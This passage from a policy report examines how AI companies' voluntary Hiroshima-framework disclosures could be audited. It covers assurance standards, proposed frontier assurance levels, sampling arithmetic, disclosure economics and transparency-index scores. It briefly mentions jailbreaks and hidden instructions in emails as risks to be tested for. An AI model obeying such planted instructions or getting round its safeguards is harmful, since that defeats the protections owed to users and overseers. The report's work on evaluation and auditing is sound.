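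The marks show who could check a statement and what the check would require, but not whether the statement is true or whether anyone has checked it. An auditor would also need to decide how many records to examine and what counts as a failure.

### Open answers or comparable ones?

The framework's supporters have a reasonable case for letting companies answer in their own way. The 24 filers in the Brookings study were 18 large companies, three medium-sized organisations and three with fewer than ten people. They included developers of the most advanced models, telecoms operators and a school. A strict form written for OpenAI would have required information that many of them don't have. A business that builds on someone else's model often can't see how that model was trained, so requiring it to answer could easily produce a misleading answer.

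Supporters also say that filling in the form helps the companies themselves. Several participants told the OECD that the work had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also says in *Reporting Framework* that participants reported internal benefits. This is plausible, because the departments that hold the answers may rarely talk to each other. However, the evidence comes from companies that chose to take part and had little reason to say it hadn't helped. Companies could also get much of this benefit by answering the questions privately, so the benefit doesn't show that the published reports are useful to anyone else.

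Companies can learn from each other's reports only if the reports are published. A company setting up its first AI risk committee, for example, can read how others have done it. But this is a weak argument for accepting vague answers, because a company learns nothing from "we have a robust process" and little from a dead link. It learns from specifics, such as who can stop a launch and what happens when the product team disagrees. Readers who want to check a practice need much the same information.

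The main criticism is that open answers can't be compared, since one supplier may describe a single model and another its entire organisation. Bogen and colleagues add that this weakens the incentive to file. A company with better practices than its rivals gets little credit if outsiders can't see the difference. Companies with gaps have a reason to prefer a format that hides them, so filers' opinions about the right amount of structure deserve some scepticism.

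Microsoft, one of the filers, says nobody can properly assess progress if each organisation measures AI risks differently, according to IT Brief Australia. It is working with MLCommons, an industry consortium, on shared benchmarks for properties such as resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Shared benchmarks would help with the missing numbers, but would do less for questions about responsibility and decision-making, where no score exists.

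Participants told the OECD that they strongly objected to ranked reports, because a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Researchers at the University of Tokyo heard the same objection when they interviewed 11 participating organisations about a scoring system the researchers had proposed. The concern about honesty is fair. If a score depends on how many controls a company reports, a company that admits to a gap scores lower than one that claims to have every control, and the OECD doesn't check which is telling the truth. But a reader can still compare two companies' answers on a single control without ranking them overall.

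It is also doubtful that flexibility always makes filing easier. People told Bogen and colleagues that open questions could put companies off, because staff had to spend time working out what to include and how to present it. This is hardest for small firms without policy specialists. Early experience with version 2.0, which is more structured, fits that view. It drew 35 reports between June and November 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025, according to the OECD's public list. The French government's recruitment of French firms probably explains part of the rise, but the extra structure hasn't driven companies away.

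Bogen and colleagues propose a compromise that combines a stable core, based on the principles of the Hiroshima process, with modules that the OECD can update. They also suggest tying updates to major changes, such as a jump in capability or a serious incident, rather than to a rigid reporting cycle. To guide filers, the OECD could publish short examples of good answers and set some minimum expectations. They suggest specific follow-up questions, such as whether the safety team is independent of the product teams and of commercial pressure, who has the authority to decide in a high-risk situation, and how staff escalate one. A company can still answer these questions badly, but readers will know what the answers should contain and can spot a vague reply more easily.

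### Marking the audited parts

They propose that filers mark which parts of a report have been independently audited. This goes further because it deals with whether the answers are true. Readers could then give those parts more weight than parts that rest only on the company's word.

In OpenAI's answer on testing, an audit would help most with the seven sentences that can't be checked without inside access. For example, an auditor could examine the list of GPT-4o testers and publish a finding on the total without naming anyone. An audit would add less for the five sentences that readers can check themselves from public information. It would add nothing for the remaining three until OpenAI rewrote them, because an auditor can't confirm that testing is "rigorous" without a standard for rigour. A company that wanted its answer marked as audited would therefore have to replace some of its vague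 descriptions with facts an auditor could check.

The mark would also distinguish filers that have passed an audit against a standard from those that have only read it. At present, when a small firm cites a dozen standards, its report can look much the same whether it has passed an audit against one of them or only read them.

Small firms may not be able to pay for an audit, so an empty audit field could make an honest company look worse than it is. The audit's date and scope would also matter. Without them, a reader might assume that a two-year-old audit of a company's information security supports a claim about how it tests this year's model, when it gives that claim little support.

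## What turns a company's statement into audit evidence?

Marking part of a Hiroshima report as audited helps readers only if "audited" has a fixed meaning. Accountants have worked out most of that meaning for other subjects. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards for auditors in many countries. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers claims about matters other than past financial results, such as a company's sustainability performance or its compliance with a law. An auditor could also use it for a claim about red teaming.

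### The elements of assurance

An assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the activity, the auditor examines it, and the intended users rely on the result. If OpenAI hired an auditor to check its Hiroshima filing, OpenAI would be the responsible party, and the users might be corporate customers or a regulator. A company can't serve as the auditor of its own work, however careful it is.

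The auditor judges the claim against criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors using them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. The IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria, so a claim of "rigorous" red teaming fails before the auditor examines any evidence.

The choice of criteria can decide the result. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. A company could likewise judge its red teaming by hours spent or by serious flaws fixed before launch, and do well on one measure but badly on the other.

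The Hiroshima questionnaire rarely sets a minimum, so an auditor may need more specific criteria to judge a company's answers. Two auditors could agree that a company had answered the question on testing and disagree about whether the testing was adequate. This problem remains even though the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives a reporting framework from a recognised organisation as an example of suitable criteria, and the OECD is a recognised organisation. To settle the disagreement, the auditors would need something like the company's own testing policy. A company can write a policy that is easy to meet, which is one reason why the criteria must be available to the users as well as the auditor.

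The auditor then needs evidence that is, in the standard's terms, "sufficient" (there is enough of it) and "appropriate" (its quality is good enough). A hundred test logs may be enough, but they are weaker evidence if the manager who made the claim also selected them. The auditor must also consider evidence against the claim.

The company also confirms in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. Hiroshima filers make a similar attestation, but an auditor compares the company's confirmation with the other evidence.

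Finally, the auditor writes a report that states a conclusion and identifies the criteria, the level of assurance and the work behind the conclusion. An auditor may use a symbol only if the written report is readily available alongside it. The HAIP Brand also leads readers to a report, but the company wrote that report.

If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, an auditor can examine that part alone. The IAASB advises auditors to consider whether the company has left out "more significant programs with less favorable outcomes". An audit of red teaming on a flagship model could mislead customers if most of them use a cheaper model that the company barely tested.

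### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance, and the wording of the conclusion shows which one a reader is getting.

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, as in one of the standard's examples, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". An error or omission is material if it could reasonably affect the users' decisions.

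In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong and states the conclusion negatively. A conclusion about red teaming might read, "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company did not follow its red-teaming policy." An auditor who has looked at very little can write that sentence honestly, so the report must summarise the work. It must also state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

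An auditor giving limited assurance may rely mostly on interviews and examine fewer records. For reasonable assurance, interviews alone are not enough to show that the company has the relevant controls, which are rules or mechanisms for preventing or catching errors. If the head of safety says that no model launches without approval, the auditor has to inspect the approvals or the software that enforces the rule.

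The IAASB describes limited assurance as a range, from barely meaningful to just below reasonable assurance. Auditors don't normally attach a percentage to either level. Both levels require equally good criteria, so a company with a vague claim can't solve the problem by choosing limited assurance, which is cheaper. It also can't switch to limited assurance partway through because the evidence for reasonable assurance is missing.

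Even reasonable assurance is not certainty. Auditors test a selection of items, and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

A conclusion can also be unfavourable. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" a stated problem. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor rejects it. An auditor issues a disclaimer when they can't get enough evidence to conclude anything. A disclaimer on red teaming would give customers reason to doubt the company's testing, because a company that tests its models properly should have the logs.

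Few accountants can judge an attack on a language model, so an auditor would probably bring in outside specialists. The auditor has to assess their competence and objectivity, and remains solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on external experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### A control on one date, or over a period

SOC 2 examinations, a form of assurance that technology companies already buy, show how much the dates matter. In these examinations, a certified public accountant reports on a service provider's controls over areas such as security, confidentiality and privacy, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

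A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically six or twelve months, according to the audit firm Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*. Suppose a company requires two people to approve every model release. For a Type 1 report dated 1 March, the auditor might confirm that the release software requires two approvals, but the company could have enabled that setting that morning. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would check that releases from across the period each had two approvals.

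Type 2 reports can cover periods of different lengths. ANS Group's *ANS 2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025) covers the 12 months to 31 July 2025. The Type 2 report that QuesTek Innovations (2025) obtained covers three months, from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. A daily backup runs about 90 times in three months, which gives an auditor plenty to test, but a developer might release only one major model in that time. Neither report is evidence that the controls worked after its period ended.

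*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that a Type 2 report contains the auditor's tests of the controls and their results. This is far more than a Hiroshima filing offers. But only people who know the system well enough to understand the report, such as customers and business partners, may use it. The company may also exclude, or "carve out", its suppliers' controls, so a firm that builds on another company's model could have a good report that doesn't cover the model provider's controls.

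Scope can also differ within one company. Anthropic lists both types of SOC 2 report for its commercial products and has a separate page for its consumer products. The SOC 2 criteria concern systems and data, so they can cover who has access to the servers that hold a model's weights, but they don't limit how often the model may give dangerous instructions.

The quality of SOC 2 reports also varies. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, describes auditors' worries about software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours. One auditor complained of template reports that are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Rushed examiners may also take the client's word on matters they should test.

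A more serious allegation concerns Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. An anonymous whistleblower has accused it of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denies this and says that its materials were standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. Whatever the outcome, auditors of AI claims will probably also be tempted to accept ready-made evidence from a dashboard without checking any of it at the source.

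### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that Microsoft cites for Copilot, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work and try to improve it. An outside certification body checks the system and issues a certificate.

The certificate that A-LIGN (2025) issued to the software company Automation Anywhere is a typical example. It confirms that, as of a decision on 21 October 2025, the company's management system met the standard for a stated scope. The broad scope includes AI agent products, the company's own models and models from other providers. A buyer can learn from the certificate which products the system covers, who certified it and when.

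Certification covers the company's management system, and the standard has no pass mark for models, so the certificate does not show how any model performed. A certified company could follow its risk process correctly, find a serious weakness, and have the right executive accept the risk and approve the launch. The company also determines the scope of its own system, under a clause listed in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), so the same certificate may cover very different shares of two companies' work.

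Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certification in January 2025. Such a certificate is a useful start for an auditor of red teaming, because the company should already have assigned responsibilities and kept records, but the auditor still has to read those records.

### Four assurance levels for frontier AI

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 deals with the possibility that a developer hides a dangerous model or deceives its auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models. Auditors at the higher levels see more of the company and take less on trust.

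| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | No glaring problems in that system | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal access to several systems, samples of test logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Practice matched policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
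| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware checks, surprise inspections by separate teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

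Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In their sample conclusions, an auditor might report after three weeks of AAL-1 testing that they found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

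The levels widen from one system to the whole company to avoid what the proposal calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. The flagship product may have strong safeguards while a version for one customer has weaker ones. Or the company may protect its public service well but leave the model weights exposed on a research server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

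The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which Brundage and colleagues concede. AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, because the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. A company could still advertise that it had passed an AAL-1 audit. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their most optimistic dates were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if significant investment began soon.

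Deep access also creates a security risk. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets each side keep its secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

Cost is another obstacle. The proposal estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. A large developer can afford that, but a Hiroshima filer with fewer than ten employees can't. The proposal also doesn't cover companies that only deploy other firms' models. Most Hiroshima filers would therefore need a cheaper, narrower engagement.

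The levels also combine how sure the auditor is with how much of the company the auditor examined. ISAE 3000 treats these separately, so an auditor can give reasonable assurance about one small, well-documented claim. That engagement would rank low on the AAL scale however solid the finding was. ISAE 3000 may therefore be more useful to a customer who wants to know whether a supplier red-teamed one particular product.

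### Rewriting "we red-team our models"

To get an audit of that narrow kind, a company has to replace its general statement with one that an auditor can test. A developer might write:

> From 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, before each release of a new or updated model to customers, at least two testers from outside the company spent a combined 40 hours or more trying to obtain output that our usage policy prohibits. They tested the version we released. The head of model safety read their findings and signed the launch decision before the release. For each release we hold the test plan, the dated attack log, a fingerprint of the tested version and the signed decision.

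The dates set the period, and "each release" sets the scope, but the developer still has to define "release." The definition should list which changes count. If it covers only changes to the model's weights, the developer could loosen a safety filter or give the model a new tool without triggering a test.

The claim also names the responsible role, so the auditor knows whose signature to look for. The required records make failures easy to recognise, and two auditors with the same file should reach the same answer. A failure might be a log that shows 31 hours of testing, a signature dated the day after launch, or a tested version that differs from the released one.

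This developer chose the number 40, and critics can argue that it is too low. The claim would be stronger if the developer also had to list, for each launch decision, the remaining serious flaws and the reason for accepting them.

Before testing anything, the auditor needs a complete list of releases. The auditor should get it from the software that deploys models and check it against public release notes. A list from the red team would be useless because it would leave out any release the team never saw.

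### What 59 clean releases show

Suppose the developer made 400 releases in the year, counting every update. The auditor picks 59 at random, examines the records for each, and finds no exceptions.

To see what this shows, assume that the company's record is actually poor and that 5% of all releases have an exception. Each release the auditor picks then has a 95% chance of being clean. The chance that all 59 are clean is

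0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (59 times) = 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

or slightly less than 5%. If more than 5% of the releases had exceptions, the chance would be lower still. A company with that many exceptions would therefore pass the test less than one time in 20, and the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the releases have one. With 58 releases the chance would be 0.051, so 59 is the smallest sample that works.

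The same method works for other exception rates. To rule out a rate of *p*, the auditor needs a sample size *n* large enough that (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 clean releases, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

The formula assumes a very large set of releases. For 400 releases, the chance of missing the exceptions is a little lower, at about 0.038, because the auditor never picks the same release twice. For small sets, sampling saves almost no work. If a developer made only 20 releases, a single exception would be 5% of them, and the auditor would have to check 19 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

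The result also can't be extended to the other releases if the company picks the 59 in the sample, or learns early which ones the auditor will pick and has time to repair the files.

If the auditor finds an exception, the 5% conclusion no longer holds. To allow for one exception and still reach that conclusion, the auditor has to plan a sample of 93. The auditor should also find out what went wrong, since a missing signature during a holiday is less worrying than a launch that an executive pushed through against the red team's advice.

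Even a sample with no exceptions doesn't prove the claim as written, which covers "each release". Up to 19 of the 400 releases could have exceptions without contradicting the auditor's conclusion, and one of them could be the year's most powerful model. A sensible auditor would examine every major release and randomly sample only the minor updates.

### Why following the procedure doesn't make a model safe

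The 59 files show that testers put in the hours and that the head of safety signed in time, but not that the testers were any good. If every team overlooked the same way of getting instructions for a nerve agent, all 59 releases could have that weakness and all 59 files would still be clean. Checking more files would not reveal the weakness.

Applying the same arithmetic to a model's answers does not solve the problem, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. If an auditor draws 59 prompts at random from a large collection and gets no harmful answers, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the prompts in that collection produce harmful answers. But an attacker can try many prompts, keep the one that works, and share it.

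Learning whether a model is safe requires attacking it directly, as AAL-1 auditors do, or repeating some of the company's own tests, as AAL-2 auditors do. The results depend on the attackers' skill, so no sample size can guarantee that the model is safe.

Checking the procedure is still worthwhile because companies are most tempted to skip or shorten tests when a launch is late, and a random check of the files is a good way to catch that.

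### What dates, signatures and hashes can prove

All of this assumes that the records are genuine. Several inexpensive techniques make records harder to alter later, but none can ensure that a record was accurate when it was made.

The fingerprint in the rewritten claim is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash when a modern method is used. If the hashes in the test log and the release record match, and both entries are honest, the company tested and released the same file.

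A hash of the weights does not cover the instructions, filters and tools that the company adds around the model, so those need their own records. It also can't show which model is answering customers, because outsiders see only the answers. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures, which let an auditor compare the output patterns of the audited model and the model in service. A match is good evidence that the two models are the same, but weaker evidence than matching hashes.

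A digital signature on a log entry shows that somebody with a particular secret key approved that exact text. It doesn't show that the person read the findings, or that a colleague hadn't borrowed the key. In a tamper-evident log, each entry also contains the hash of the one before it, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But a company that controls the whole log could rebuild the chain, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. The outsider's copy also shows that the entries existed by the day the hash was received, even if the company set back its own clock.

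A company could also archive a dated copy of each web page its Hiroshima report links to and include the copy's hash in the report. Readers could then confirm that the archived copy was the page the company relied on when it filed.

None of these techniques can detect a lie in the original entry. A tester who worked 10 hours but enters 40 still produces a valid entry with a valid signature. The techniques also can't reveal a test that was never logged. A company could hire a red team, dislike the results, hire another and record only the second. To find out, an auditor needs records the company doesn't control, such as the testers' own time sheets and invoices, or an employee willing to talk.

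## Why do companies disclose, and why do they stay silent?

No company has to file a Hiroshima report or open its test logs to an auditor, so how much evidence outsiders get depends on what a company gains by providing it. Economists have studied this choice since around 1980, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods. They start from an argument that almost every seller should disclose.

### The unravelling argument

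*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can print the exact number on it, something vaguer, or nothing. Buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the label, so the seller gains nothing by lying.

A rational buyer who reads "at least six apples" on a box concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Any seller with at least one apple therefore does better by printing the true number. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and economists call this effect unravelling.

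The same thing should happen with AI companies. Suppose the quality of their safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Each earns an amount equal to the quality buyers believe it has. If all companies stay silent, buyers assume the average, and everyone earns 50. Every company above 50 then gains by proving its score. Once those companies disclose, the silent ones average 25, so every company above 25 gains by disclosing too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, and this continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain.

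Grossman showed that even a monopolist discloses everything, because buyers compare what the seller said with what it could have said. Under these conditions, a law that forces companies to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

### Costs, ignorance and trusting readers

The conditions are demanding, and economists soon worked out what happens when they fail.

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). The cost might be an audit fee, but he was mainly interested in the damage when rivals learn something useful. Suppose it is 10, and call the score at which companies start to disclose *t*. The silent companies then have scores from 0 to *t* and average *t*/2. A company exactly at the cut-off earns the same either way:

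*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20

Companies that score below 20 stay silent, and buyers correctly value them at 10 on average. A company that scores 19 would have 9 left after paying to disclose, which is less than the 10 it gets by staying silent. Silence is still a bad sign, but buyers no longer take it to mean that a company is the worst.

Ronald Dye studied a different problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which is that buyers often can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. A developer that never tested its model for some danger has no result to publish, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. Suppose disclosure is free but half the companies have never measured their quality. Those that have measured it disclose only if they score above about 41, because that is the average quality of the silent group,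 which combines untested companies averaging 50 with tested companies that scored below 41.

This matters for AI because so much testing is optional. It also complicates the case for a law that makes companies publish whatever they find, because such a law would have to require testing too. In the same simple model, a company that must publish all its results earns 50 on average if it tests. If it doesn't test, it has nothing to publish and also earns 50, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

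Readers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number and chose whether to show it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players showed high numbers and hid low ones, but many guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The players who hid numbers expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average.

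Suppose disclosure costs 10 again, and half the buyers assume that a silent company is average. A silent company now earns halfway between *t*/2 and 50, so the cut-off satisfies:

*t* − 10 = ½ × (*t*/2) + ½ × 50, so *t* ≈ 47

Nearly half of all companies now stay silent. The table shows how the cut-off moves in this example.

| Cost of disclosing | Buyers who take silence as average | Companies that know their own quality | Score below which companies stay silent |
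|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | All | 0 |
| 10 | None | All | 20 |
| 0 | Half | All | 33 |
| 0 | None | Half | 41 |
| 10 | Half | All | 47 |
| 10 | All | All | 60 |

Some buyers don't ask about a risk because they don't know it exists. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a seller whose product may have a harmful effect that only some consumers have heard of. In the model, the seller is less likely to disclose anything about the effect when a larger share of consumers are unaware of it. For example, a business that has never heard of hidden instructions in emails won't think less of an AI supplier for leaving them out of its documents.

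A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means. For AI, a public list of questions showing which ones a company left unanswered could be enough.

### Claims nobody can check

So far we have assumed that a company can stay silent but can't lie. Grossman contrasts facts a patient can look up, such as which medical school a doctor attended, with the statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague for anyone to verify.

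Unravelling doesn't start if buyers can't verify claims. A company with a score of 5 can write "100" as easily as a company that deserves it, so buyers ignore the claims and value every company at 50. Economists call such free, unverifiable statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can carry some information if the speaker and the listener partly share interests. Here it carries none, because every company wants buyers to believe it scored 100. If good safety work costs money and earns nothing extra, companies have less reason to do it.

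Companies face consequences for some lies, including the risk of a lawsuit. But that risk is small for a phrase like "rigorous testing", because a court would have as much trouble as a reader deciding what it means.

Only insiders can check many of the claims in Hiroshima reports. An audit makes such claims verifiable to outsiders, but the audit fee becomes a cost of disclosure. By Verrecchia's reasoning, high fees would keep some decent companies silent along with the bad ones.

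Grossman also suggests that sellers can offer warranties when quality is hard to describe. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe and more common in badly built cars. An AI company could similarly promise to compensate customers if its product leaks their data. This works only for failures that customers can notice and the company can afford to pay for, which rules out the most severe risks.

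### Responsible Care, a voluntary programme without penalties

Membership of a voluntary programme can also be poor evidence of how a company behaves, if the company can join without changing anything. The best-known test comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association later adopted a programme called Responsible Care, whose members committed to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

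Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the government. Members improved no faster than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a member can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

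One objection is that members weren't a random sample of the industry. Companies with old, dirty plants may be especially keen to join, and those plants may be slow to clean up. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme. The programme looked worse in this comparison, with membership raising toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

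A better objection is that Responsible Care aimed to do more than cut emissions. In a companion study of industrial accidents, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents by roughly 70%, so the programme did change behaviour, at least there. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. If so, a voluntary programme works best where it promotes what is already in a company's own interest. The trade association also began to require outside certification in the 2000s, after the period these studies cover.

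Like the early version of Responsible Care, the Hiroshima framework relies on companies' own accounts, and the OECD is not publicly known to have removed any participant. Researchers could test Responsible Care because American law already required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they were members. But there is no comparable public record of how well AI companies test their models, so nobody could yet run the same study on Hiroshima filers.

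### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers can at least measure how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It has 100 yes/no indicators, each for a specific piece of information about the company's flagship model. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it publishes enough information, flattering or not.

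The researchers asked 23 companies for a report addressing every indicator, and seven provided one. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored each company separately and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies could respond before the scores became final, and scores rose by almost ten points on average at that stage.

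IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) came next, followed by a middle group from Anthropic (46) to Alibaba (26). Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. If unravelling worked well, most scores would be near the top.

The other ten companies didn't take part and have no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy. Another said such transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, although the three top scorers all have that focus. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

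Microsoft declined to take part in the index the same year it filed the longest Hiroshima report. The index covers specific facts and publishes a grade, while the 2025 Hiroshima form let companies choose how much to disclose and had no grade. A company that wants credit for openness at little risk would prefer the Hiroshima form, although Microsoft may have had other reasons.

### Did transparency really fall?

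The index's average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's own researchers, reports the drop. No newer edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026, and other researchers were still using the 2025 indicators that autumn. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), for example, applied 24 of them to what developers publish about the first stage of training.

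Much of the 17-point drop comes from changes in the index. Of the 100 indicators, only nine stayed the same, 36 are reworked versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Some are also stricter. For example, companies used to get a point for any clear description of several things a model could do, and now have to list the capabilities they specifically trained it for.

The group of companies also changed. The four developers added in 2025 all scored low, averaging 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points, from about 55 to 49. Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. That probably lowered their scores, since a company's own report can include facts that the researchers would never find.

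Individual answers give the clearest evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and the company's score fell from 60 to 31. But IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, even though the indicators were stricter. Some large developers became more secretive, but the headline figure overstates the change across the industry.

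### What the scores reveal about motives

The scores fit several of the explanations for silence. Companies disclosed least about the resources used to build their models, which is what rivals would most like to know. They earned on average 27% of the available points in that area, compared with 46% on the model itself and 49% on its use. Google said that specific computing figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". Anthropic gave the same standard answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary. Copyright lawsuits are another reason to say little about training data.

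IBM earned all 34 points for resources, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. From gaps like this, Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much priority a company gives it. That conclusion may be premature, because some companies have more to lose from disclosure than others. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, and it has released the model's weights publicly, so its computing figures are probably worth much less to a rival than Google's.

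Some of the claimed drawbacks of disclosure also look smaller than companies suggest. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet they and six other companies in the index explain how they protect their model weights from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies with a public commitment on this subject had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the index itself, which led some companies to disclose the information for the first time, so specific public questions can apparently prompt disclosure where general commitments did not.

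The type of customer matters too. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two consumer companies. Business customers have more at stake and more staff to read documents, so they are more likely to notice what is missing. Four companies is a small sample, though, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

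Like the players in the laboratory game, companies were also much keener to publish good news. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, which help sell the models. Only four published tests of their models' risks at release, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards work.

None of the 13 adequately disclosed how many of the test questions were already in the model's training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well without being more capable, so this number affects how far readers should trust the test results. A company with a low overlap should want to publish it to embarrass its rivals. Perhaps none did because too few readers would care, or because some companies have never measured it.

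How much a reader holds silence against a company should depend on how much disclosure would have harmed the company. *Silent Updates* (2026), a separate scorecard of model providers, cautions that a low score shows missing disclosure and isn't evidence of misconduct. Under the simplest unravelling model, readers should judge silence much more harshly. A good company has reasons to keep the size of a training run from rivals, so silence about it is weak evidence of anything. Silence is more suspicious when disclosure would be harmless, such as saying whether the company has a whistleblowing policy.

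### What the largest companies say about AI risks

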